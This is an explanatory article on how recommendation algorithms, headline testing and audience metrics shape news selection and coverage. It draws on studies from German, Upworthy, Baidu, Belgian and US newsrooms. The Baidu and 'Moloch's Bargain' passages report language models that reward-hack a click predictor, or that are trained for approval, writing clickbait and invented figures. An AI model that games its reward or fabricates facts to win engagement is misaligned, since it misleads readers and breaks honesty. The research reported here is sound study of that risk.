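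The algorithm's advantage over the editors depended on having enough recent personal data. Editors did better with readers who had visited up to about three times since the trial began. The algorithm did better from around five visits, and by 50 visits it was getting 18.5 percent more clicks than the editors, after which further visits added little. When a coding error cut off new personal data for the first six days of January 2018, clicks on the algorithm's choices fell 11 percent below clicks on the editors'.

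For readers with ordinary tastes, the algorithm matched the editors even without any personal history, and its recommendations improved on days after the site had drawn more visitors. The extra visitors didn't improve recommendations for readers with unusual tastes, who accounted for most of the algorithm's early losses. A single ranking built from everybody's clicks, like the one in the crime and budget example, also lacks personal data, so it works for the average reader but less well for everyone else.

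The editors also did better when the news was surprising. On the 20% of days when demand for some topic was unusually high, the algorithm's gain of about one click per 1,000 sessions became a loss of about the same size. When German athletes won Olympic gold medals, the editors clearly did better on sports stories. On the days of two political surprises, a resignation and a turn in the coalition talks, the algorithm still drew more clicks to politics than the editors did, but its lead shrank. Claussen and colleagues attribute the editors' advantage to professional knowledge of rare events. Part of it may be due to the software, which updated its scores for each reader only once a day. A system that updated every few minutes might have caught up within hours.

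The algorithm also narrowed what each person read. On a standard index of concentration, readers' clicks on the fourth slot were about 6 percent more concentrated by topic under the algorithm. The effect grew as people visited more often, and it was stronger among those whose reading was already narrow. This narrowing is a drawback, but it did not turn readers away from public affairs, because the algorithm's slot drew more clicks on politics than the editors' slot did. The same 80 or so articles also stayed on the page for everyone. If the algorithm had decided which articles to commission, its effect on what the public could read might have been quite different.

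These percentages come from the 2021 working paper. The published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), supports the main pattern. Algorithmic recommendations can get more clicks on average, while editors do relatively better when there isn't enough personal data and when preferences vary more. The paper also estimates that clicks would rise by up to 13 percent if the site used whichever did better in each situation, such as the editor for new visitors and the algorithm for regulars. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* (Kizielewicz, 2023), Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, adds that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones, and that the results may apply only to outlets funded by advertising.

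The trial measured how well editors and software each attract clicks, so the 13 percent gain is not evidence that human judgment corrects the algorithm. The editors at this outlet watched audience figures closely, and the mix of topics they put on the home page matched what readers clicked. If an editor had put the council budget in fourth place because residents ought to know about it, that would have counted as a poor choice in the trial. A combination of editors and software that raises clicks by 13 percent could also increase the pressure to favor popular stories.

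The commercial case for automation also depends on clicks rising across the whole site. Claussen and colleagues calculated that automating the whole home page would earn the outlet about $18,270 a month in extra advertising if clicks rose 3.75 percent sitewide. A data scientist would cost about $7,200 a month. But the algorithm controlled only one slot, which receives about 3 percent of the site's clicks, and a gain limited to that slot would be worth about $550 a month. Clicks elsewhere on the page rose for readers with long histories but fell for newcomers.

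### Automated front pages since then

Publishers have since let software fill far more than one slot. In an award entry listed by INMA (2026), the International News Media Association, the Norwegian publisher Amedia reports that fully automated front pages raised click-through rates by 16 percent. It also reports that personalization increased total clicks by 12 percent, and that each user saw 15 percent more content. Showing different groups of readers different lists of top stories reportedly raised each item's click-through rate by 70 to 80 percent.

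The front page of Aftenposten, a Norwegian daily, combines articles that editors pick by hand with others chosen by an algorithm that editors control, according to IJNet's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization*. The system weighs editors' signals against each reader's interests. Subscribers' click-through rate on front-page items rose by roughly 25 percent.

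Those gains are larger than the German one, partly for reasons that have little to do with better software. Aftenposten's figure covers subscribers, who tend to visit often and leave a long record, and the German algorithm also did best with such readers. Amedia's figures come from an entry written to win a prize. The German trial is stronger evidence, despite being eight years old, because it was randomized and academics analyzed it. Still, the newer figures suggest that the commercial incentive to automate has grown since 2018.

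### Clicks as a stand-in for value

None of these tests measured whether the extra clicks left readers better off. People click before they read, so a click measures the appeal of the headline and picture. Suppose 20 percent of the people who click on the crime story finish it, and 70 percent of those who click on the budget story do. Out of every 1,000 views, the crime story gets six finished readings and the budget story gets seven. An optimizer that ranked stories by finished readings would put the budget story first, even though the readers and the stories were the same.

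The best direct evidence that what people engage with differs from what they want to see comes from social media. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

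People rated the engagement-based selection 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological one, a difference too small for most users to notice. But the political tweets it selected were rated 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones and expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own earlier experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. An engineer looking only at time spent would conclude that users preferred the ranked feed, including the political tweets they said they wanted less of.

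Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. A newsroom that ranked by stated preference might similarly lose uncomfortable political stories. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and many of the tweets they judged were not news. The size of the gap could be quite different for articles from a single newspaper.

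Engagement also covers several behaviors, which can favor different posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American X users said they valued, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (correlation 0.30), while posts the algorithm moved up the feed tended to go against them (correlation -0.15).

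Replies may be part of the explanation. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values, but the posts they replied to hardly did, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post with five likes and two replies scores 59, while one with 30 likes and one reply scores 57. The data on individual behavior cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism experimentally. For a news outlet, choosing which behavior to count is an editorial decision, because an agent that ranks by comments will tend to favor stories that start arguments.

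An optimizer responds to preferences that readers already have. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analyzed more than 10 million posts with news links on seven platforms in January 2024. They measured news quality with ratings of 11,520 sites by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so a large following couldn't skew the result. Links to the lowest-quality sites received about 7 percent more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones. The pattern held on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement.

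That finding weakens the idea that switching off the ranking would be enough, since people gave more likes to weaker sources even without it. Users still shared high-quality news far more often, and it received much more engagement in total. The study is observational and covers a single month. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, notes that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are missing because the researchers couldn't get the data.

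A 7 percent lead would make little difference if a site gave out exposure in proportion to engagement, but under the simple bandit rule, the leading story gets 95 percent of the views once the software has settled on it as the leader. The risk is greatest for outlets that draw on many outside sources, as Moj Kraj does. A newspaper choosing among its own reporters' stories has less variation in quality for an optimizer to exploit, although stories on different subjects can still differ widely in popularity, as the crime and budget stories do.

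Better measures of what readers want would still leave out everyone who doesn't read the story. A report on the water contract may lead the authority to reopen the bidding, which would lower bills for households that never saw the article. Economists call such effects externalities. Claussen and colleagues similarly note that some articles may be worth more to society because they help people make better-informed political decisions, such as how to vote. An optimizer can't count these benefits because its log contains only the people who saw the headline and what they did next.

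## How headlines and angles are tuned to reader response

An optimizer can change what readers learn from a story without moving it on the page. The facts are the same, but somebody has to decide which one goes in the headline and which ones go in the ninth paragraph. Scholars call this framing, and it amounts to selection within a story. If the water contract story opens with household bills, readers who stop after the first lines never learn about the missing rival bids.

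In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote five headlines for each of 60 events: one neutral, one with a negative verb, one combining emotional wording with an approximate number, one positive, and one in the passive voice. For the water contract, the neutral headline might be "Water authority awards contract without rival bids," the negative one "Water authority dodges bidding on contract," and the positive one "Water authority fast-tracks pipe repairs." A passive headline could leave out the authority. The researchers also coded 63,926 Chinese news headlines from January to September 2026, and only 36.1 percent had no identifiable framing device.

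### A headline test, step by step

Publishers use A/B tests to find out which headline draws more readers, showing visitors different headlines for the same article at random. *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2019) describes the usual procedure. A writer or editor enters two to five headlines into the testing software, which shows one to each home page visitor and records whether they click. The test often runs until one headline's lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Some systems then show everyone the winner automatically, while others report the result and let staff choose.

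The American site Upworthy, founded in 2012, grew quickly by packaging stories for social media and tested nearly everything it published. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reprints the results of one test, on a story about gas drilling in New York. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views (0.56 percent). Another, on how to help New York stay "Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes," got 19 clicks from 2,639 views (0.72 percent). The winning headline, which called Yoko Ono the "Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking," got 34 clicks from 2,734 views (1.24 percent).

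If the Yoko Ono and water-supply headlines were equally appealing, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The Yoko Ono headline's lead over the "Un-Fracked" headline is less certain, since a gap of that size would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. Over the next 100,000 views, the Yoko Ono headline would bring about 1,240 people to the article, and the water-supply headline about 560.

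However, about 99 of every 100 people who saw the winning headline did not click on it. The headline was all they read of the story, and it didn't mention the water supply. The test measured only the response of the people who clicked.

### What the Upworthy archive showed

Upworthy let researchers publish the records of 32,487 tests it ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used them in *Negativity drives online news consumption* to find out whether negative words attract clicks. They started with 22,743 tests, covering about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks, and kept 12,448 of them after applying filtering rules they had set in advance. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised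 the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

These relative changes are small. Upworthy's average click-through rate was 1.39 percent, so one negative word would lift it to about 1.42 percent, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views. The Yoko Ono headline's advantage over the water-supply headline was more than 20 times as large. No editor could have noticed the effect of a single word in one test, because detecting it reliably would take about two million views per headline and Upworthy's tests gave each headline around 3,600. But software that learns from thousands of tests can detect an effect this small and use it in every headline on a site.

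Upworthy assigned readers to headlines at random, but its editors chose the wording, so a headline with "wrong" in it may also have had a better hook. The dictionary is also crude, since it counted the "kind" in "kind of important" as positive.

Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that 22 percent of the tests had probably not assigned readers properly, likely because a server stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone until the copy expired. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests, and the results were nearly identical. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a study of 24,333 pairs of headlines, also had nearly identical results without them. It too found that negative emotion words and longer headlines win clicks.

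These results are more than a decade old. Click-through rates were already lower for Upworthy's later stories, and Robertson and colleagues attribute the decline to the style losing its novelty. Newspaper readers today may also respond differently from people who came to a viral site in 2014.

### How newsrooms took up testing

By 2018, more traditional newsrooms were running these tests too. Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed ten people that summer, nine from publishers and one from a company that sells testing tools. Five of the publishers had formal testing systems, one was building a system, and three improvised by rewriting the headlines of underperforming stories and watching the figures.

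All of them wanted more traffic, and most saw little conflict with quality, because they expected headlines that conveyed a story well to draw more readers. They learned much the same rules from the tests, such as including numbers and striking quotations, naming important people, and starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why." Some then tested less, because the rules rarely changed.

Testing also gave more influence to the staff who ran the software. One of them described telling editors that a story about puppies and babies should have a puppy photo, because past data showed that readers click more on puppies. The editors found this hard to dispute because both sides treated the data as neutral. Vandendaele's *Online headline testing at a Belgian broadsheet* describes a similar back-and-forth among sub-editors, who weighed clicks against their journalistic instinct and the paper's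 brand.

Editors could veto an inaccurate headline, although in two newsrooms the software published the winner automatically. But Hagar and Diakopoulos found no concern among interviewees about which frames testing might favor. The staff regarded every headline in a test as a fair account of the story. That reasoning is sound for a single test but much weaker when applied to hundreds. An editor might approve two headlines for each water story, one about contracts and one about bills, and the software might choose bills every time. An editor would have approved every published headline, but people who only skim the site would never learn how the authority awards its contracts.

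Testing can also change the headlines and articles that staff write. One interviewee said that some reporters deliberately wrote clickbait headlines to win tests, because winning gave their stories more views on the site's feed. Another interviewee valued testing as a way to train junior writers to find stronger angles "before they even start writing a story."

### Predicting the winner

An A/B test sends much of its traffic to losing headlines, and a news story may be stale before the test ends. Some small sites gave up testing because they had too few visitors to get clear results. A bandit method wastes less traffic because it shifts readers toward the better headlines during the test, but it has no click data on a new headline, which is known as the cold start problem. Ye and colleagues designed LOLA to give the bandit a starting estimate by having a language model predict each headline's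 click-through rate. Upworthy's editors had written all the headlines, so the model only had to predict clicks.

LOLA, a method for choosing which headline to show readers, uses a model from Meta's Llama family, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 12,376 Upworthy headline tests. It gives the model's prediction the weight of 1,000 views, so a predicted click rate of 1.2 percent counts as 12 clicks. Each headline then gets two scores, one based on real clicks alone and one that also includes the predicted clicks. Both scores include a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as views accumulate, so a headline few people have seen can still be shown. LOLA ranks headlines by the lower of their two scores and shows the next visitor the one ranked highest.

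The table shows how this works when the model has overrated one headline and underrated another. Each has had 1,000 real views in a test with 3,000 views so far, and the bonuses use the settings that Ye and colleagues chose.

| | Overrated headline | Underrated headline |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click-through rate | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Real clicks in 1,000 views | 6 | 12 |
| Score from real clicks | 0.60 + 0.72 = 1.32% | 1.20 + 0.72 = 1.92% |
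| Score including the prediction | 0.90 + 0.51 = 1.41% | 0.90 + 0.51 = 1.41% |
| Lower score | 1.32% | 1.41% |

When LOLA includes the prediction, the headlines tie because the model's error offsets the difference in readers' clicks. The real clicks then keep the overrated headline's score down, so the underrated headline comes out ahead.

Ye and colleagues tested LOLA in a simulation based on click rates logged by Upworthy. With 50 views per headline, it got about 9 percent more clicks than a standard A/B test and 7 percent more than a bandit without predictions. With 1,000 views per headline, the gains were about 5 and 2 percent. The model's predictions alone picked the best headline in 47 percent of tests, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Ye and colleagues also asked ordinary people to pick the catchier of two headlines, and their choices were no better than chance.

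Stronger language models have not made picking the best headline much easier. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a newer 8-billion-parameter model on Upworthy data, and it picked the best of about four headlines only 47 percent of the time. This is partly because many tests have no clear winner, so the headline with the most clicks may have come first by chance.

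Jung and An tested their trained models on 2,892 pairs of headlines in which one had clearly won, and the main model chose the winner 86.5 percent of the time. Without that training, the same model was right 53.7 percent of the time when asked which headline it would click. Anthropic's much larger Opus 5.5 was right 72.1 percent of the time.

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model also favored headlines phrased as questions, although questions lowered clicks. In one pair, both that model and Opus 5.5 chose a headline that named Batman and his PTSD and ended with a question. It had a click-through rate of 0.27 percent, while the other headline, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree," got 1.20 percent.

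An agent that is only prompted for clickable headlines is a fairly weak optimizer. A publisher that trains a small model on its own click records would have a much stronger one, and the training is cheap. Ye and colleagues spent about $3 on rented computing for theirs.

### Letting a model write the headlines

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese search company Baidu in which a language model writes the headlines as well. It ran on a feed with about 100 million daily users. The model writes several headlines at once for each item. Training rewarded headlines that a second model predicted would get clicks, that stayed faithful to the content, that departed from the editor's original, and that varied from one another. A bandit algorithm tries the new headlines on users alongside the original. Once there is enough data,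 another model picks a headline for each user, based on details such as age, education and estimated spending.

The system raised click-through rates by 2.57 percent and the time users spent by 0.87 percent compared with the original headlines. Chen and colleagues take the extra time as evidence that the new headlines are not clickbait. But if that figure is each user's total time, the average click probably led to slightly less reading than before, because clicks grew much more than time did.

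Chen and colleagues also trained a version without the reward for faithfulness. In offline tests, removing that reward raised the score for predicted clicks from 11.4 to 12.8 and lowered the score for faithfulness from 80 to 47. They call this reward hacking, because the model used clickbait and invented claims to exploit weaknesses in the click predictor.

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a more adjustable method, in which one smaller model steers a language model's headline rewrites toward engagement and another steers them away from clickbait. The operator sets how strongly each one steers, so a technical setting determines how much exaggeration the publication accepts. The clickbait examples used in training were neutral headlines rewritten by a language model, so the method may miss tricks that human headline writers use.

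Personalized headlines create another difficulty for editors. Two neighbors could see different headlines on the same article about the water contract, one about bills and one about bidding, and neither would know what the other had seen.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to win an audience's approval makes it less truthful. They gave two models that were small even by 2025 standards, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about news articles. For the last task, the closest to newsroom work, they supplied CNN and Daily Mail articles and asked for posts "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts."

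In training, the model wrote two posts about each article. Twenty simulated readers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then chose which post they would like. Each reader had a short biography, and some biographies described film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou kept the majority's choice and trained the model to write more posts like it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the readers thought of both posts. El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

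The training made the posts more popular with the simulated readers. After the second version of the training, Qwen's posts won 57.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's, and Llama's won 52.4 percent.

El and Zou then had a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, check the posts for disinformation. After the second version of the training, the share of Qwen's posts that it flagged rose from 1.66 percent to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The paper's abstract highlights this as a 188.6 percent increase. Llama's share fell from 7.78 percent to 5.53 percent, or from about 80 posts to 57.

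El and Zou report that disinformation rose by an average of 71 percent across both models and both versions of the training. They averaged the percentage changes, which gives a lot of weight to Qwen because its rate before training was so low. If you average the rates instead, disinformation rose from 4.7 percent of posts before training to 5.2 percent after, an increase of about 11 percent.

The result was also unstable when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Qwen's rate fell after the first version of the training but rose after the second, from 2.70 to 4.79 percent. Llama's fell after both. The untrained Qwen's rate was 1.66 percent in the original experiment and 2.70 percent in the repeat, so differences of about one point may reflect only which posts the model happened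 to write. Qwen's rise after the second version was larger than that and appeared with both audiences.

GPT-4o checked for any number in a post that did not appear in the source article, and "disinformation" is a strong word for that. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post said 80. A newsroom can't publish that error, but software can catch it fairly easily by comparing the figures in the post with those in the article. The same check would pass a post about the water contract that led with bills and never mentioned the missing bids, because all its numbers would be right. We can therefore learn little about framing from the experiment.

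Only the sales task involved real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56 percent). No people judged the news posts, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented facts because they know things from other sources.

The experiment suggests that telling a model to stay faithful may not be enough once its training rewards approval. Qwen had that instruction and still invented more figures. Baidu's model, whose training reduced rewards for unfaithful headlines, scored 80 for faithfulness, slightly above the 76 for a version trained only to imitate popular headlines. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose. Neither shows how often errors would get past the AI verifiers at an outlet such as Redazione Zero.

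### Whether testing helps important stories

The main argument for testing headlines is that important stories often reach few readers because their headlines are dull. Testing also does less damage than ranking, because it compares headlines for one article and doesn't push council news down the page to make room for crime. If Upworthy was going to publish the fracking story anyway, a headline that doubled its readers was a gain for public-affairs news, although some of those extra readers might otherwise have clicked on another story.

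It is less certain that clear headlines win. In the Upworthy data, Robertson and colleagues found that readers clicked more on longer headlines, which have more room to explain what happened. Simpler wording also helped slightly, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when they let the influence of emotional words vary from story to story. The newsroom staff who spoke to Hagar and Diakopoulos believed that good headlines draw readers, but they were relying on experience, and their own software measured quality by clicks. In both the fracking and the superhero tests, the winning headline gave less information about the subject than one it beat. Two examples are weak evidence, though, and the researchers chose them for other reasons.

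A headline that gives the main fact also gives people less reason to click. If 10,000 people see "Water authority awards contract without rival bids" and 1 percent click, 100 people read the article, but all 10,000 could learn about the missing bids from the headline. If 3 percent click on "Why your water bill is about to rise," 300 people read the article, but only those who reach the ninth paragraph learn about the bids. The second headline would win an A/B test based on clicks by three to one. A publisher could instead ask a sample of visitors the next day what the water authority had done, and choose the headline that led to the most correct answers.

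## How measured popularity changes what is reported next

Audience figures can also affect what a newsroom covers next. Suppose a local site runs the water contract story and a story about a burst pipe on Monday, and by Tuesday morning the contract story has 900 views and the pipe story has 3,000. The editor might keep the pipe story on the home page longer, send a reporter back to the flooded street, or post only the pipe story on Facebook. Next month, with one free reporter and two possible stories, she might choose the kind that drew more views. These choices give readers more chances to click on pipe stories, so the next figures partly reflect her earlier decisions.

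Researchers have found that popularity influences later coverage in newsrooms run by people, but the effect is usually small and varies widely between newsrooms.

### Keeping popular stories on the home page

A 2014 study by Lee, Lewis and Powers followed three New York news sites for two weeks to see whether editors moved stories after readers clicked on them. On average, a story that rose one place in popularity fell 0.15 places in prominence, but the sites differed. Popular stories moved up on one site and down on another, and the third site showed no effect.

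Zamith (2016), in *On Metrics-Driven Homepages*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Every 15 minutes from October 18 to December 20, 2014, his software saved the home pages of 14 of the 50 largest American newspapers, leaving out three days around the midterm elections. It recorded the five most prominent stories on each page and the top five on the site's public list of most-viewed stories. That gave him 29,465 different stories.

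Editors and readers mostly preferred different stories. At the median newspaper, only a third of the prominent stories reached the most-viewed list, and 22 percent reached it while still in a prominent position. Zamith concluded that popularity could hardly have affected how long the others stayed prominent. That doesn't quite follow, because an editor can also demote a story for failing to reach the list.

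He then excluded the six newspapers where few stories became popular in time and analyzed the other eight. At seven of these, a story on the most-viewed list was less likely to lose its prominent position within the next 15 minutes. The risk was 22 percent lower at The Washington Post, 62 percent lower at The Star-Ledger in New Jersey, and somewhere in between at the other five. At the eighth, the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, popular stories were 21 percent more likely to lose their position.

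Reductions of that size can keep a story up for several more hours. Suppose an ordinary story has a 5 percent chance of removal every quarter of an hour, so that it stays up for five hours on average. If the risk were 22 percent lower, it would stay up for about six and a half hours, and if the risk were 62 percent lower, for about 13. Readers would go on clicking during the extra hours, which would help keep the story on the list.

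Popularity had much less effect on a story's exact position. Climbing one place on the most-viewed list changed a story's position an hour later by at most 0.27 places, usually downward. *Editorial Judgment in an Age of Data*, Zamith's 2015 doctoral dissertation on the same subject, had described the effect of popularity as "fairly muted" in selection and greater in de-selection. An editor who wants clicks has reason to keep a popular story, because people are still arriving for it, but to put a newer one above it, because regular visitors have already read the popular one.

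Bright and Nicholls (2014) found much the same in a month of data from five British news sites. Stories on a most-read list had a 26 percent lower risk of leaving the home page, and the effect was similar for hard news, such as politics and business, and soft news, such as entertainment and sport. The effect was more extensive at the quality papers than at the tabloids. Tabloid editors may already have been choosing stories that readers would click, and so may have learned little from the list.

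All three studies have the same weakness. A link between a story's popularity and how long it stays prominent doesn't prove that editors were responding to click data, because a plane crash gets a lot of clicks and stays at the top of the page even if no editor looks at the figures.

### Deciding which stories to follow up

A follow-up takes more work than leaving a story on the page, because somebody has to report it. Welbers and colleagues (2016) studied five Dutch newspapers over six months using cross-lagged analysis, which tests separately whether earlier clicks predict later coverage and whether earlier coverage predicts later clicks. Storylines from the most-viewed articles were more likely to get further coverage. Zamith specifies that this held on the websites of three of the five papers. Journalists in Welbers's study also cited professional norms as a reason for resisting metrics,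 which suggests that asking editors how much they respond to clicks is a poor way to find out.

The event itself may still explain part of the result. If the head of the water authority resigns the day after the contract story appears, the story will have had many readers and will also need a follow-up.

To study whether clicks affect follow-up coverage, economists Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim looked for something that would change the number of clicks on a large Indian newspaper's website without changing the importance of the news. They reasoned that people go online more on rainy days, when they stay indoors, and less during power cuts. If a story that breaks on a rainy day gets more follow-ups than a similar story on a dry day, the extra clicks are the likely reason.

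Yildirim told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, that about 700 extra clicks led to roughly three more days of coverage and three more articles. If a rainy Monday brought the story about the missing bids that many extra clicks, the story could get about three more days of coverage. She didn't say how many clicks a typical story received, so it's hard to tell whether 700 is a lot.

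The method depends on rain and power cuts affecting follow-up coverage only through clicks, which is doubtful in some cases. Heavy rain can itself be news and can keep reporters from reaching other stories. A power cut that affects readers may also slow down the newsroom.

Sen and Yildirim found the effect for hard news and no significant effect for soft news. Yildirim took this as reassurance that traffic data won't fill newspapers with cat pictures. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. In an experiment by Lamot and Van Aelst, journalists reacted only to figures on soft news. Sen and Yildirim's result still shows that popularity can lengthen coverage of public affairs. The contract story would benefit if many people read it on its first day and lose out if few did, and how many read it depends partly on the weather.

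### Choosing what to post on Facebook

Posting an existing article on Facebook takes a few seconds, so it is the easiest way for a newsroom to act on audience figures. In *What the Metrics Say*, Lamot (2021) used the outlets' own audience figures to analyze all 10,579 items that five leading Belgian outlets published online in four consecutive weeks. Lifestyle, travel and entertainment generally got more views on Facebook than politics, the environment and social affairs, and the outlets' Facebook pages carried a softer mix of news than their websites.

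Four weeks are too few to show that the pages were getting softer. The finding is also about what the outlets posted on Facebook, since the political articles were on their websites all along. But people who get their news from Facebook see only what the outlets post there.

The most detailed study of the loop is *Metrics in action* (Mukerjee, Yang and Peng, 2023). It covers 2.23 million posts from 2015 to 2019 on the Facebook pages of 29 outlets popular with Americans, from The New York Times and NPR to Breitbart, along with the reactions, comments and shares each post received.

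The researchers first used software to group words that tended to occur together in each of the 60 months, which produced 1,005 topics. One topic from December 2019 contained "impeach," "vote" and "democrat," and another contained "gift," "tree" and "santa." Two of the researchers then labeled every topic by hand as partisan politics, entertainment or other. Partisan politics covered politicians, scandals and divisive issues such as gun control. Entertainment covered celebrities and sport, but also health tips and most crime. The "other" category included a volcanic eruption in New Zealand, and would probably have included a water contract.

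For each outlet and day, one study compared engagement with a topic's posts to the average for all posts that day. It then tested whether a topic that did well one day took up more of the outlet's posts the next. Big events raise both engagement and coverage, so the study adjusted for how much the outlet had already been posting on the topic, how much all the outlets were posting on it, and how well the topic was doing across all of them.

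When engagement with a topic doubled, the outlet's coverage of it rose by 0.02 standard deviations the next day. This is a small change, because a standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies. If a topic's share of an outlet's posts typically varies by five percentage points from day to day, the increase would be a tenth of a point. At the outlets' average of about 42 posts a day, that would be one extra post every three or four weeks. The effect was no longer statistically significant beyond four days.

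Breitbart responded most, at 0.07 standard deviations. Outlets with more conservative audiences tended to respond more (a correlation of 0.41), but Mukerjee and colleagues attribute most of this to a few outlets, including Breitbart and the Washington Examiner. The correlation was 0.48 for partisan topics alone, where Sean Hannity's page was also among the most responsive. Responsiveness on entertainment was not significantly linked to political slant. Some outlets, including Breitbart and TIME, did respond to figures on entertainment, while The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal did not.

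Mukerjee and colleagues expected outlets in general to respond more to partisan politics and entertainment than to other subjects, but in the main analysis they didn't. When the researchers repeated the analysis with broader topics, each covering six months, the outlets did respond more to entertainment, so the evidence on entertainment depends on how narrowly one defines a topic.

The design detects quick reactions much better than slow ones. It defined topics within a single month and removed each topic's average, so it would largely miss a subject that gradually took over an outlet's page during a year. It also can't show who in the newsroom was reacting. As Mukerjee and colleagues point out, social media editors may respond to the numbers while reporters keep choosing stories by their own judgment.

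*How Social Media Metrics Shape News Production*, a replication of the study, appeared in *The International Journal of Press/Politics* in January 2026. Anyone relying on the 2023 figures should check them against the replication. Rongxin Ouyang presented related results at a conference in Cape Town that June, and the media scholar Axel Bruns published his notes on the talk as *Introducing the Bartik Instrument to Assess the Relationship between Audience Engagement* (Bruns, 2026).

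Ouyang used 2.2 million Facebook posts and 4.5 million tweets from the same five years. Labor economists use the Bartik instrument to predict changes in a town's employment from national trends, which helps them avoid mistaking local accidents for causes. Ouyang presumably did something similar with outlets and platform-wide trends in engagement. Coverage and engagement influenced each other. One direction was clearly stronger on Facebook, and the two were about equal on Twitter. Outlets again differed, possibly because of a few ideological outliers, and the patterns shifted around the 2016 presidential election.

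The talk is consistent with the 2023 study, although Bruns's notes omit effect sizes and which direction was stronger on Facebook. The talk is also not fully independent evidence. *The Metrification of Online News Production*, a National University of Singapore project page, lists Ouyang as a colleague of Mukerjee, Yang and Peng.

### When the platform changes the figures

Audience figures from a social platform depend on the platform's software as well as on readers. In March 2016, Twitter began ranking tweets instead of showing them purely in order of time. In Jönköping University's *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024), Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz measured the result for German newspapers, using the same papers' Facebook posts as a comparison. Within 30 days, likes on the papers' tweets rose by 20 percent and retweets by 15 percent. Outlets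 and topics that were already popular gained most, and sensational content gained more than quality news.

To an editor comparing February's figures with April's, readers would have seemed to be developing a taste for sensational stories, though their tastes may not have changed. If she had assigned more such stories in response, she would have unknowingly let a software company's decision influence what her reporters covered.

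Newsrooms also respond to what they expect a platform to reward. Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of major American newspapers and found the online ones more politically slanted and more emotional. After Facebook announced a major change to its ranking, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved toward that of the print ones. The speed suggests that editors acted on the announcement before they had many new audience figures, and that at least some of the earlier slant was a response to Facebook's incentives. A newspaper can change its headlines overnight when incentives change, but it can't reopen a closed council beat as quickly.

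### Why some newsrooms respond more than others

Part of the difference is financial. The sociologist Tomás Dodds spent August 2017 to February 2018 in the newsrooms of the Chilean television station Canal 13 and the newspaper La Tercera. Chilean outlets get little public subsidy and compete hard for advertising. According to an editor at Canal 13's news site, social networks supplied about 70 percent of the site's traffic, and Facebook supplied 90 percent of that, or almost two-thirds of the total. The editor compared Facebook to a supermarket that would put the site's stories at the back if the site didn't follow Facebook's instructions.

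*Popularity-driven Metrics* (Dodds, de Vreese and colleagues, 2023) describes how audience figures for past stories led to new assignments in a newsroom. The web content editor knew that stories about the medical drama *Grey's Anatomy* and the singer Selena Gomez did well. When he saw Gomez cry while talking about the friend who gave her a kidney, he knew at once that the story would work, and at least 500 people were reading it at any moment that morning. He seldom turned down a reporter's idea outright and usually suggested a better angle, so a researcher who collected rejected stories, as in the "Mr. Gates" study, would have found few.

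The site also had a large Mexican audience, for reasons nobody in the newsroom could explain, and the same editor knew that a story about the Mexican singer Belinda would attract readers. Chilean water bills don't affect that audience. An outlet that uses audience figures to assign stories serves whoever visits, and those visitors may not be the people who depend on it for local news.

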